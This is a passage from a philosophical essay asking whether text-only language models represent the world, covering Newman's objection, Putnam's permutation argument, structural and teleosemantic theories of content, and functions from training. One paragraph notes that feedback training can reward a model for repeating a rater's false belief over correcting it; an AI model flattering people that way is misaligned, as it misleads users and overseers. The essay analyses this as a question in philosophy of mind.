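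Russell would also have denied that people and models are in the same position. He thought that we know our percepts by their quality as well as their structure. A person who hears a high note knows what it sounds like, but knows the unperceived cause of the sound only by its structure. Ontic structural realists might discount this difference, but by "structure" they mean more than a map of similarities. Ladyman and French mean modal structure, which concerns what would happen under various conditions. Newton, for example, explained why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth, and physicists kept his explanation, along with its predictions about other cases, when they replaced his theory of gravity. To have this kind of structure, a model would need to be able to work out what would change if the Moon were closer, not just place its vector for "moon" near its vector for "tide".

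Søgaard's premise has exceptions as well. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the English word "dragon" has a vector near those for "serpent" and "monster", its Portuguese counterpart has the corresponding neighbours, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. They are arguing against the idea that such shared structure reveals reality at its most fundamental level. The example also limits what Søgaard's argument can establish about reference. A word that names nothing can have as stable a place among its neighbours as a word that names something, so having such a place can't be what makes a word refer.

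An older objection applies even when the structure of the representations matches the world perfectly. It therefore also counts against a possible reply to the dragon case, that cities are a better example and structure might be enough wherever the match is good.

### Newman's proof

The mathematician Max Newman raised the objection within a year of Russell's book, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928). He counted two collections as having the same structure when their members can be paired one to one so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although a line on paper is nothing like an acquaintance.

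Newman then observed that such a match is always available. Take any collection B with a relation S, and any other collection A with the same number of members. Pair off their members in any way you like, and write g(x) for the partner of x. Now define a relation R on A by the rule

R(x, y) if and only if S(g(x), g(y)).

By this definition, R holds in A exactly where S holds in B, so the two collections have the same structure. The proof uses no fact about A except its size.

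Suppose four people sit in a ring and each knows only the two people beside them. A cup, a lamp, a shoe and a brick can be given the same structure if we define a relation that holds between cup and lamp, lamp and shoe, shoe and brick, and brick and cup, and between no other pairs. Russell's own logic allowed even such an arbitrary relation, because it treated a relation as the class of all the pairs it holds between.

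This result damages Russell's position. If we know nothing about the relations in the physical world except their structure, then all our knowledge of it has the form "there is some relation R under which the world has structure W". Newman proved that any world with the right number of things fits that description. Demopoulos and Friedman write in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how many things there are. Newman thought this was plainly wrong about physics. Whether matter consists of atoms, for instance, is a question about structure. He compared it to asking whether the London Underground consists of stations that a map can show as single dots, though each has its own layout. Physicists had to gather evidence to answer the question about atoms, because counting things couldn't have answered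 it.

Demopoulos and Friedman give the same result in another form, which has a close parallel for language models. They write a physical theory as Π(O; T), where O stands for its terms for observable things, such as pointer readings, and T for its theoretical terms, such as "electron". On their reading, Russell thought that our knowledge goes no further than

∃t Π(O; t),

which means that there are some things and relations t that fit the theory's pattern and have the right observable effects. Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that if the theory is consistent and everything it implies about observations is true, then its Ramsey sentence is bound to be true as well, provided that the world contains enough things. Russell had wanted to say something about the world beyond our observations, and he ended up saying only that the observations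 come out right.

A text-only model has text in place of observations. Suppose it grasped the world only in the sense that some relation among things in the world matched its vectors. By the same reasoning, this would add nothing to the fact that the model predicts text well, except that the world contains at least a certain number of things. Sceptics about language models already accept that they predict text well, so the structural argument in this form doesn't establish the further conclusion it was meant to support.

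### Four points and four towns

Newman's proof depends on being free to make up a relation after seeing the data. Suppose that a model's vectors for four names lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 4, and that we want to match them to four things in the world. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair them off. If we may make up any relation among the four things, all 24 pairings are perfect matches, whatever the things are.

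Now suppose that the things are towns on a straight road, at 0, 10, 20 and 40 km, and that the relation must be distance, with one unit between points standing for 10 km. Only one pair of points is 4 units apart and only one pair of towns is 40 km apart, so the end points must go with the end towns. The point at 4 is also in the only pair 3 units apart, and the town at 40 km is in the only pair 30 km apart, so those two go together. This fixes the other pairings too, so there is only one way to match the points to the towns.

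| Positions of the points | What they are matched to | Relation that must carry over | Perfect matches out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | Any four things | Any relation, made up afterwards | 24 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | Towns at 0, 10, 20, 40 km | Distance | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | Towns at 0, 10, 20, 40 km | Being at most 10 km apart | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Towns at 0, 10, 20, 30 km | Distance | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | Towns at 0, 10, 20, 30 km | Distance | 0 |

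The last row matters most for Newman's objection. If the relation has to be distance, the match can fail, so finding one tells us something about the points. So it isn't trivial that a probe can recover latitude and longitude from a model's vectors. The researchers chose latitude and longitude before they looked, and a linear probe can only stretch, turn and shift the vectors, so it can't fit a separate relation to each city.

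But fixing the relation doesn't always determine which point goes with which town. When the towns are evenly spaced, the row of points fits equally well in either direction. A coarse relation can leave the same ambiguity even when the spacing is uneven. If the match only has to preserve which towns are at most 10 km apart, the towns at 0 and 20 km can be swapped. Real maps are much less regular, but real matches are only approximate, so a wrong pairing may score almost as well as the right one.

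Choosing distance between towns also assumed that the points should be matched with towns at all. Four trains that leave at noon, 12.10, 12.20 and 12.40 fit the points 0, 1, 2 and 4 just as well, with minutes in place of kilometres. Demopoulos and Friedman distinguish this problem from Newman's. Russell had already noticed that a system of geometry fits certain sets of numbers as well as it fits physical space, and he could answer that physical space is the important case because it is connected to our percepts. Newman's problem remains after we have decided which things we are talking about, because those things stand in countless relations to each other.

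### Real relations and important ones

Newman argued that his objection would stand even if Russell excluded relations made up by listing pairs. He called such relations fictitious, and defined them as relations whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. Suppose we want a structure in which one event has a relation to each of three others, and have named the four events a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces exactly that structure, and it isn't a mere list of pairs. Similarly, someone could stick price tags of £0, £1, £2 and £4 on the cup, the lamp, the shoe and the brick. The differences between the prices would then match the distances between the four points, and a difference in price isn't a fictitious relation.

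Russell could still say that such relations are trivial and that physics is about the important ones. Newman answered that we can compare relations for importance only if we know more about them than which things they connect, and Russell had ruled out such knowledge. To keep the distinction, Russell would have had to treat importance as a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman found absurd.

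In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, Li, Karamolegkou, Søgaard and colleagues (2023) reply to Newman's objection as it applies to language models. They compared models' word vectors with brain scans of people who were taking in the same words. They argue that the objection applies only to the bare claim that some relation exists, whereas they specified two relations in advance, nearest neighbours among the word vectors and nearest neighbours among the brain responses. The two relations matched much better than chance, which their definitions did not guarantee.

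This is a good defence of the measurement, but Li and colleagues go too far when they say that the two relations are the same one and that Newman proposed this as a remedy. Nearness between two patterns of blood flow and nearness between two lists of numbers are the same only in the abstract sense that both are distances in some space. Newman's actual remedy required us to know what the relation is.

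Researchers specified the relation, which is harmless if the question is whether a model's vectors mirror a domain. But if a match is informative only because a researcher picked out distance as the relation that counts, then any aboutness it gives the vectors seems to derive from the researcher. Something other than an interpreter has to make distance the relevant relation for the vectors to be about towns in their own right. The replies to Newman differ over what that could be.

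### Putnam's permutation argument

Newman asked whether structure can pick out a relation. Hilary Putnam, who devised the Twin Earth example, later made the problem more acute with a related argument that even the truth of everything we say doesn't determine what our words refer to.

Start with the normal interpretation of a language, on which "Warsaw" refers to Warsaw and "is north of" applies to pairs of places in the usual way. Now take a permutation π, which reshuffles all the things in the world so that each thing goes to exactly one thing and nothing is left out. We get a second interpretation in two steps:

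- Each name that referred to x now refers to π(x).
- Each relation word that applied to x and y now applies to π(x) and π(y), and to no other pairs.

Suppose π swaps Warsaw and Paris and leaves everything else unchanged. On the new interpretation, "Warsaw" refers to Paris. "Is north of" changes too, and now applies to Paris and Kraków because Warsaw is north of Kraków. So "Warsaw is north of Kraków" is still true. The changes cancel out in every other sentence too, including those with "all" and "some", because π leaves no object out. Putnam showed that one can choose the new interpretation so that each sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation, not just the actual one. In his best-known example, "a cat is on a mat" is reinterpreted to be about cherries and trees.

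For a language model, this means no amount of correct text could settle what its words refer to. If a model answered every question about Europe truthfully, its answers would be just as true on the interpretation that swaps Warsaw and Paris. Its activation vectors wouldn't settle the matter either, because they stay the same whichever interpretation we adopt. Researchers who try to describe a network's internal steps as an algorithm run into a similar problem if they put no limits on how the steps may map onto the algorithm.

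The natural reply is that "Warsaw" refers to Warsaw because Warsaw, and not Paris, caused people to use the name. Putnam answered that the permutation also reinterprets the word "caused". On the new interpretation, the sentence "Warsaw caused people to use the name 'Warsaw'" is still true, although "Warsaw" refers to Paris.

The philosopher David Lewis thought that this answer missed the point. According to a causal theory of reference, a name must actually be causally connected to the thing it refers to. It isn't enough to add a sentence about causes to the language and interpret it so that it comes out true. Paris doesn't have that connection to the name "Warsaw", so the permuted interpretation is wrong. Lewis's reply is convincing, and someone defending a language model can use it too. But it gives up the idea that structure is enough, because it relies on causation to settle what words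 refer to.

### What could pick out the right relation

Rudolf Carnap encountered Newman's problem independently in his 1928 book, *The Logical Structure of the World*. As Demopoulos and Friedman explain, he wanted to define every scientific concept by purely structural descriptions. For example, he identified the visual field as the only class of sensations with five dimensions. His system rested on a single basic relation, which holds between two experiences when a person remembers one as similar to the other. To make the system purely structural, he had to replace even this relation with a description of its structure, and he saw that countless artificial relations would fit that description. He therefore allowed only "founded" relations, those that correspond to something we can experience, and suggested treating "founded" as a basic concept of logic. But whether anyone can experience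 a relation isn't a matter of logic, so Carnap was relying on something besides structure. His restriction also doesn't help a text-only model, unless such a model has experiences. Li and colleagues trace to Carnap the idea that a structural match can ground content if the system uses the relations. This condition is more promising for a model, but it differs from Carnap's, which was about experience rather than use.

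Lewis's own solution was that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, and that words tend to refer to the most natural candidates that fit our use of them. Ramidi and Scharp motivate this idea with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so our past use of "green" fits both properties. If green is the more natural property, "green" refers to green. Distance would likewise be a more natural candidate than a relation that someone invented to connect a cup, a lamp, a shoe and a brick.

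Naturalness doesn't depend on an interpreter, and it could help fix what a model's words mean as much as what ours mean. It is less clear whether it extends to much of what people write about, such as capitals, postage stamps and justice, because Lewis's clearest cases of natural properties come from physics. The philosopher William Demopoulos objected that scientists can make significant claims about relations that aren't natural, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. A match also involves a second relation, the one between the model's vectors. Physics gives no reason to call the straight-line distance between two vectors more natural than the angle between them, and the two measures can give different results. A better reason to prefer one would be that the model's later layers respond to it.

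Restricting the relations to causal ones fits Ramidi and Scharp's account. Kraków's position affects which journeys people make from it and what they write about them, and that writing shaped the model's vectors. No such causal history connects the vectors to an invented relation among household objects. The restriction therefore answers the charge of triviality without relying on a researcher's choice, and it seems the most useful for language models of those considered so far.

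Its weakness is that structure passes along every link of a long causal chain. The layout of the cities leaves a trace in people's experience, then in their sentences, and then in how often pairs of names appear together. The vectors match every link to some degree, and every link helped to cause them. In Russell's example, the printed page and the light coming from it share a structure, yet we read the page and not the light. The shared structure can't explain why. Williams raised this difficulty for models, whose vectors for city names might be about the use of the names and not about the cities.

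### Newman's own remedy

Newman thought Russell could save his theory only by admitting that we know at least one relation directly. He suggested causal proximity, which holds between events that overlap or happen near each other in space and time. If we know what that relation is, then it is a real discovery that physical events have a certain structure under it. Russell had mentioned causal continuity, but Newman pointed out that the name alone doesn't help. If we define causal continuity as whatever relation has structure W, the original objection still applies. If we know anything more about it, then we know something that isn't structural.

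Newman pointed out two problems with the remedy. We presumably learn what proximity is from percepts that occur near each other, and then have to extend the concept to atoms, which nobody perceives. And if we can know one relation directly, it is hard to see why we shouldn't know other things directly too. Russell conceded in a letter of April 1928 that his claim to know only structure was either false or trivial. How he saw the challenge is still disputed. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published text of the letter is missing a crucial "not".

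If a text-only model has anything like percepts, they are tokens, and the proximity it encounters is proximity in a text. It would have to stretch that concept much further than we do to reach proximity in space, since adjacent words often name things that are far apart, as in "flights from Warsaw to Tokyo". A few concepts need no stretching, because text contains instances of them. Three tokens are three things, and one token comes before another just as one event comes before another. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi made a similar point in defence of structural realism. They argued that words such as "extended" apply both to things we can observe and to things we can't, so we can keep their ordinary meaning when we reduce the rest of a theory to a pattern. Demopoulos replied that we would still learn only about observations and the number of things from the resulting theory. Even if he is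 wrong, Melia and Saatsi's point would help a model with "three" and "before" much more than with "Kraków".

### Whether the objection proves too much

Nothing in Newman's proof or Putnam's argument is specific to machines. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends the objection to all theories on which perceiving something means having an experience that it causes. Putnam's permutation works on English as people speak it. If these arguments showed that a model's words don't refer, they would also show that ours don't, which hardly anyone believes.

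We can accept Newman's objection without denying that human words refer. If structure alone can't fix what words refer to, and our words do refer, then something besides structure fixes it. The objection therefore refutes the claim that matching structure is sufficient for reference, in people as much as in models, but it doesn't show that models lack whatever else is needed.

One can also accept the parallel and lower the standard for both. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Ioannis Votsis argues that structural knowledge may be the most we can hope for, and that Newman failed to show that structural claims are uninformative. He appeals to W. V. Quine's doctrine of ontological relativity, which holds that we can say what a speaker's words refer to only relative to some way of translating them. If translating a foreign word as "rabbit" and as "attached part of a rabbit" both fit everything the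 speaker says and does, then on this view there is no further fact about which it refers to. A model whose words had no fixed reference would then be no worse off than we are. But this doesn't support the claim that the model's vectors are about cities in any stronger sense than the translations allow, and few people who make that claim would be satisfied with the weaker sense.

Structure can still determine much of a mapping once something else has fixed part of it. If any relation is allowed, tying one of the four points to its town leaves six ways to match the others, and it takes three ties to leave only one. If the relation is distance, one tie is enough, even when the towns are evenly spaced. For a thousand cities, we would need 999 ties if any relation were allowed, but with exact distances on a flat map, ties to three cities that don't lie on one line are enough. The chains of use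 that Mandelkern and Linzen describe might give a text-only model ties of this kind, though they wouldn't by themselves make distance the relation that counts.

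## When a structural match counts as representation

Most philosophers who explain representation by structure hold that a match becomes a representation when the system that contains it uses it. If a rat's brain uses nearness to find routes through a maze, then nearness counts for the rat, whatever a researcher thinks. No one has to pick out the relation that counts, as someone had to pick out distance in the replies to Newman.

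### Adding use to resemblance

Chris Swoyer argued in 1991 that structural matches are valuable because they let us draw conclusions about one thing by examining another. For example, a walker who measures a route on a map can learn its length without leaving home. But she already understands maps, so her case can't explain how anything gets original intentionality.

Later theorists tried to describe use without a user who understands. In 1996 Robert Cummins separated what a representation matches from its target, the thing the system applies it to. A town plan with a bridge in the wrong place perfectly matches some possible town and is wrong only about the town where someone is using it. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) argued that no map reader is needed, because a system interprets an inner structure if the structure changes how the system is disposed to act towards the thing it matches.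 Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) required the match itself to make a causal difference, so that a looser match would make the system do worse. Nicholas Shea (2018) explained what counts as doing well or badly in terms of the history that gave the system its habits.

Williams finds broad agreement behind these differences and quotes Lee and Calder's summary of it. A system exploits a correspondence if it carries out a task whose outcome depends on a component that resembles the things the task involves, and success depends on how closely the component resembles them.

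The best-known example is place cells, neurons in the rat's hippocampus that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other. Suppose a rat knows an area where it can get from its nest to some food by way of a corner, or by a ramp and then a tunnel. In several proposed models of route planning, the network runs "offline" while the rat is still in its nest. Activity spreads from the nest cell along the strong connections and reaches the food cell in two steps through the corner cell, but in three through the ramp and tunnel cells, so the rat takes the route through the corner.

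Now suppose someone builds a wall between the corner and the food. The connection between those two cells no longer matches anything in the maze, so the rat picks a blocked route, and the mismatch explains why it fails. If the brain does work like this, the example meets all of Lee and Calder's conditions. The cells also do more than detect where the rat is, since the food cell is active while the rat plans its route, far from the food.

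Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, set a higher bar. They start from a definition of a match that applies to the rat as follows. Let a be a type of brain state, such as "corner cell active", and let f(a) be the type of situation that goes with it, such as "rat at the corner". There is an exact match if, on every occasion b,

the brain's state on b is of type a if and only if b is of type f(a).

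They then relax this so that it only has to hold for some occasions and some types. Almost any two things match to that extent, so whether a match counts as representation depends almost entirely on how close it is and what the system does with it. Mamak and Miłkowski require the system to evaluate whether its information is accurate, for example by checking one source against another. A typewriter responds to every keystroke but cannot detect a typing error. The rat would meet the requirement if hitting the wall led it to revise its connections. A language model would have to do more than answer questions from stored coordinates. It might, for instance, have to register a conflict when a prompt puts Kraków north of Warsaw.

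### How a representation can be wrong

Jerry Fodor raised the disjunction problem for theories on which a state is about whatever causes it. Suppose someone enters a certain state whenever she sees a horse, but also when she sees a cow on a dark night. We want to say that she has mistaken the cow for a horse. But if the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about horses or cows on dark nights, and it was right both times. We could explain away any other error by adding its cause to what the state is about. This matters because a state that can never be wrong doesn't seem to represent anything.

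Structural theories also have to explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a rat's network matches the layout of a maze, and someone then builds a wall across one of the openings. The network still perfectly matches the old maze and any other maze with that layout. Something besides the match has to make it a wrong map of this maze instead of a correct map of another one. Cummins's answer is that the rat is using it in this maze.

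Many philosophers now answer Fodor by appealing to function, an approach known as teleosemantics. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that flies past, including a thrown pellet. The habit persisted because it usually caught flies, which fed the frog's ancestors. The state that triggers the snap therefore has the function of detecting flies, and it is in error when a pellet sets it off. Learning can provide functions too, if an animal keeps a habit because of what the habit achieved.

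This rules out the pellets, but it doesn't make the content fully definite. Williams, following Shea, describes the frog's target as flies "(or nutritious objects)", and the history fits both descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers have worried too much about this kind of indeterminacy, since a theory of representation only has to be good enough to explain behaviour. That seems reasonable for frogs. But for a language model, the whole dispute is about whether the model's state tracks the city of Kraków or the way people use the city's name.

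### Which relations a model responds to

Williams applies the idea of exploitation to text-only models in two parts, one of which he calls causal sensitivity. He illustrates its absence with an example from Shea. Neurons differ slightly in colour, so someone could pair the neurons in your brain with things around you so that differences in hue matched some relation between those things. The match would be real, but the hues wouldn't represent anything, partly because no process in the brain responds to them.

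The geometry of a language model could be idle in the same way. A researcher can measure distances between activation vectors whether or not the model does anything with them. At least one part of the model does respond to relations between vectors. To decide how much information to pass from token j to token i, self-attention computes a score,

score(i, j) = (Q hᵢ) · (K hⱼ),

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two activation vectors, and Q and K are tables of numbers learned in training. Suppose that the vectors are (3, 4) for Poland, (4, 3) for Warsaw and (0, 5) for France, and that Q and K keep only the first number of each. Poland and Warsaw then score 12, but Poland and France score 0, although the cosine between them is a fairly high 0.8. This part of the model responds to a relation between the vectors, but not to the one that a table of cosines would show. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*,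 also looks for structural representation in how attention compares activations. He contrasts it with some ways of numbering tokens, which are as arbitrary as coat-check numbers and mirror nothing.

Williams's evidence is an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that some models get from a country to its capital by adding a vector, and that the same vector works for many countries. When they took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that the model works out the step from France to Paris and repeats it from Poland. The result is also compatible with a simpler mechanism that adds the same vector for every country and never compares two vectors. Even if Williams is right, this shows only that the model is sensitive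 to steps of this kind. A claim about distances, or about one region of the space lying inside another, would need separate evidence.

### Which match explains success

Sensitivity only requires a system to respond to its own inner structure. Williams imagines that the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and that the brain responds to the distances between its patterns. The patterns don't represent asteroids, because the frog's success at catching flies has nothing to do with where the asteroids are. He calls the missing condition success relevance, meaning that the system must succeed because its inner structure matches that particular outer structure.

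Asteroids are easy to exclude as what the vectors represent. Word statistics are much harder to exclude, because they resemble the world and also bear directly on what a language model does. But the statistics can differ from the facts. Williams thinks "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja", although Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. He therefore proposes changing the vectors to match the facts more closely and the statistics less, or the reverse, and seeing which change helps the model more.

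Whether a match with the world helps to explain how well a model does depends on the model's task. In Williams's example, Poland quietly moves its capital to Kraków. The model's step from Poland to Warsaw still matches the way people write but no longer matches the political facts, so "Warsaw" succeeds as a prediction but fails as an answer. The vectors are the same for both tasks, but only question answering depends on their match with the political facts.

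Even if a model's task is prediction, it may track more than words. Williams points out that a predictor could work out the true capital of a country as an intermediate step. For example, to continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct answer and then alter it. Another model could do the same task by going straight from the word "Poland" to the word "Warsaw", and its representations would then have different contents.

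A researcher could stipulate the task, as the philosopher Harding accepts, but then the content would depend on the researcher again. Williams prefers Shea's account, on which the task is set by whatever stabilised the behaviour, whether natural selection, the individual's survival or learning from feedback. For a language model, that is most obviously training. Pre-training stabilises a habit of producing likely text, whether or not it is true. Human raters may mark an answer down because it is false, so a model that has learned from their ratings can have the task of answering correctly.

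Williams concludes that it is a live possibility that text-only models represent the world, and that experiments have to decide whether they do. The abstract of the version published in *Mind & Language* keeps this conclusion but gives more prominence to the rival hypothesis. Half of the thesis there is that researchers must first carefully rule out "more deflationary" contents, such as contents about words. Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They survey the leading theories of representation, including informational and structural ones, and find strong evidence on each that a model's activations represent the world. But the informational theories they discuss rely heavily on probes, and a successful probe is compatible with a match to word statistics.

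### Functions from human feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière go further than Williams. They think some models already have states that refer to the world, because those states carry information about things in the world and have the function of carrying it.

They think the information condition is easier to meet. Text carries information about the world because people living in it wrote the text, and the order of words can match the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". A model is connected to uranium through other people's words, as most people are.

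The function is harder to establish, because a model's immediate job is to predict tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this proximate function from ultimate functions, such as describing things accurately, which a model fulfils by predicting tokens. Their main argument that models have ultimate functions concerns post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their simplified example, judges choose the more truthful answer from each pair, and an algorithm makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Training strengthens or preserves internal states that carry information about the world because they help produce the chosen answers, so carrying that information becomes their function. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have such states, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

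*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, disputes which function this gives them. According to the paper, the vectors of a pre-trained model represent how often words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than facts. This is a serious objection because a frog that swallows a pellet goes hungry, whereas a model can be rewarded for its mistakes. A model that repeats a judge's false belief gets the same reward as one that tells the truth, and a model that corrects the judge may get less.

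Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that good judges look things up, and that the judges' beliefs are mostly true because they respond to the facts. The facts would then help explain what training preserved, at least on subjects where the judges are reliable. Their case is also stronger when training doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. For example, some training rewards a program only if it runs and passes its tests, so a programmer's mistaken belief that it works makes no difference.

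### Functions from predicting text

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. A model could memorise sequences of words, or it could learn the hidden facts behind many different sequences, which takes much less storage. For example, a thousand cities form 499,500 pairs. To predict sentences saying which city in a pair lies further north, a model could store an answer for each pair, or it could store a thousand latitudes and compare them. Since there are far more ways to describe the world than there are states of the world, training pushes models to track the states.

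Their best example is a model trained only on records of Othello games, which developed internal states that track the board. They concede that games are a special case because they have a fixed set of pieces and strict rules, whereas ordinary text is messy. They therefore expect prediction to produce functions like this only in limited domains.

They suggest that a prompt can also create such a function temporarily. Patel and Pavlick gave models a few examples that paired colour names with numerical coordinates, then asked for the coordinates of another colour. Whether the answer is right depends on the colour. But the prompt doesn't change the models' parameters, and no selected state remains after the conversation, so this looks much less like the history that gives hearts their function.

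The efficiency argument is a good reason to expect compact internal structure, but it doesn't establish that the structure is about the world. The thousand numbers might be latitudes, or they might summarise which city names people describe as northern. If the text is accurate, the two lists agree and would predict it equally well. The Othello example avoids part of this difficulty because the rules tie legal moves strictly to the state of the board, but one could still describe the board as a pattern in the move records.

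Williams's remark that pre-training never registers falsehood does not by itself refute the argument from pre-training. Natural selection never registers whether blood is moving, either, since it depends only on survival and reproduction. Pumping blood is still the heart's function, because that is how hearts contributed to survival and reproduction. Similarly, an internal state could have the function of tracking capitals because that was how it contributed to prediction. If Poland then moved its capital, that state would be wrong even though the model's prediction was right.

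Williams can accept this, since he allows that a predictor may develop internal steps whose function is to match the world. He thinks experiments have to show that a particular model has developed them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the evidence from games already shows this for some models. Their remaining disagreement is therefore mainly about how often this happens in ordinary language models, and neither side claims to know.

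### Identical models with different histories

If functions come from history, two identical models can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for an untrained model whose random parameters happen to equal those of a trained one. They add that none of its answers would count as correct or incorrect for the model itself, because no process had favoured some of its outputs over others. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to change that by giving its states functions.

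In another of their cases, two models have the same parameters, but one went through pre-training and post-training, while the other had only pre-training and reached those parameters by coincidence. The second model's states would refer to things in the world only to the extent that pre-training alone can provide reference. States that refer in the first model because of human feedback would not refer in the second.

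So even a complete measurement of a model's activation vectors could not settle what its states are about, because that also depends on how the model got them. Critics may ask what content explains if a duplicate without content gives all the same answers. A defender can reply that content explains why the trained model has parameters that produce correct answers, whereas the duplicate has them by pure luck. The duplicate might also soon acquire content. Shea counts a contribution to a system's own survival as another source of functions, so if a company kept the duplicate running because its answers were true, its states might acquire functions without further training.

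In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod accepts that an indirect link to the world is not unusual, but thinks the difficulty lies in function. Grindrod argues that pre-training made language models so impressive and that fine-tuning is comparatively marginal, so it would be strange if fine-tuning determined whether a model has intentionality.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system is impressive is separate from whether its states have content. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system could do remarkable things without any. This answers the objection as Grindrod put it. The objection's premise has also become less secure, since fine-tuning is increasingly central to what models can do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post.

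A related difficulty is how far the new functions extend. Suppose pre-training produced a state that tracks a small village's location, but no question in post-training involved the village. Then human feedback neither strengthened that state nor preserved it for being accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to accept this, since they limit their claim to domains where the feedback emphasised factual accuracy. So within a single chatbot, "Paris" might refer because of post-training, while the case that the village's name refers would rest entirely on the more controversial argument from pre-training.

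### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to the whole strategy. (The article appeared in 2026, in a journal issue dated 2023, and answers Coelho Mollo and Millière's revised paper.) He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals such as frogs, which already have direct contact with the things their states track. The same frog detects the fly and starves if it misses. With a language model, these roles are split. People have the contact with the world, the model produces text, and the text is scored in training. The model's connection to the world therefore comes from its raters.

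A sniffer dog has no interest in explosives, and it gets its treat only because a handler knows which suitcase contains them. Its response still seems to be about explosives, or at least their smell, which suggests that borrowing a standard isn't a problem in itself. But the dog does smell the suitcase, and Cojocariu's more important claim is that a text-only model has no such contact. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly is taken away, whereas a model's states about fire vary only with text about fire. He calls the frog's connection to the fly causal coupling and the model's connection to fire causal ancestry.

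He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. For them, "outside" comes to mean a lethal vacuum, and "heavy" and "light" change meaning in the weaker gravity. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until it learns from text the settlers have written. The example shows how a model can lag behind the world, but it is less clear that it shows a lack of reference. A letter from a relative on Earth might contain the same bad advice, and it would still be about going outside. Our thoughts about Napoleon are also about him, even though they aren't coupled to him as the frog's detector is coupled to the fly.

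Cojocariu can reply that the relative has dealt with air, doors and weather directly, and that her grasp of distant things builds on this. In his view, a child already has a stable pattern of experience with cats when she learns the word "cat", and she attaches the word to that pattern. He thinks a system that starts with words can't get from them to the experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their blog post that a model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they deny that it rules out reference. Cojocariu's account may well explain how people come to understand "cat". To refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, though, he needs the further claim that nothing can refer without such experience, and he builds that claim into his definition of grounding.

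He also compares a model to pictures. A photograph preserves the layout of a scene and has an excellent causal connection to it, but he says it doesn't refer to the cat it shows. An AI-generated picture may look the same without coming from any particular cat. The comparison counts against theories that say resemblance is enough for representation, but not against theories that require the system to use the resemblance. A photograph doesn't use its layout to do anything, whereas a model may use its vectors to produce an answer.

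Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a middle position, that models may have a derivative kind of reference that reaches the world through language. Rhee thinks it is misleading to picture reference as a single hook between a word and a thing. We judge whether people are referring to Paris by how they use the name, including whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and keep to the topic. Training turns the traces of such practices into relations among vectors. This view fits the geometric evidence well, but calling the reference "derivative" leaves open whether it is the model's own. A child who learns about Paris from a teacher can still refer to the city herself, and the same could be true of a model.

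### Representing only appropriate text

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, considers a different kind of representation. He treats a language model as philosophers of science treat a map or a model of a pendulum, and asks what its users may properly infer from it. He argues that the answer depends on norms of use. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even when someone uses it to navigate Brussels, because the map isn't supposed to be used that way.

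Ruyant concludes that, by this standard, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts. Its makers define the class when they filter the training data and decide which answers to reward. A conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction, in which the model helps the user imagine how an exchange with a helpful expert might go. Like the tourist in Brussels, people who take the output as a direct description of the world are misusing the model.

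He gives three reasons for denying that models represent the world directly. Many tokens are word fragments, such as the "und", "es" and "ired" that some systems split "undesired" into, and these fragments don't stand for parts of anything in the world. Developers also train the models on text instead of measurements of the world, and they call them language models rather than world models.

We can't infer much about a model's internal states from any of these reasons. The later layers combine information from several tokens, so a vector can be about a whole name even if each token is only a fragment of it. The name engineers chose for a product doesn't determine what happens inside it. And text can carry information about other things, as light does for the frog. Ruyant could accept all this, since he asks what a model represents to its users, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its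 states represent within the model. A model could be a tool for producing appropriate text and still contain states about cities that help it produce that text.

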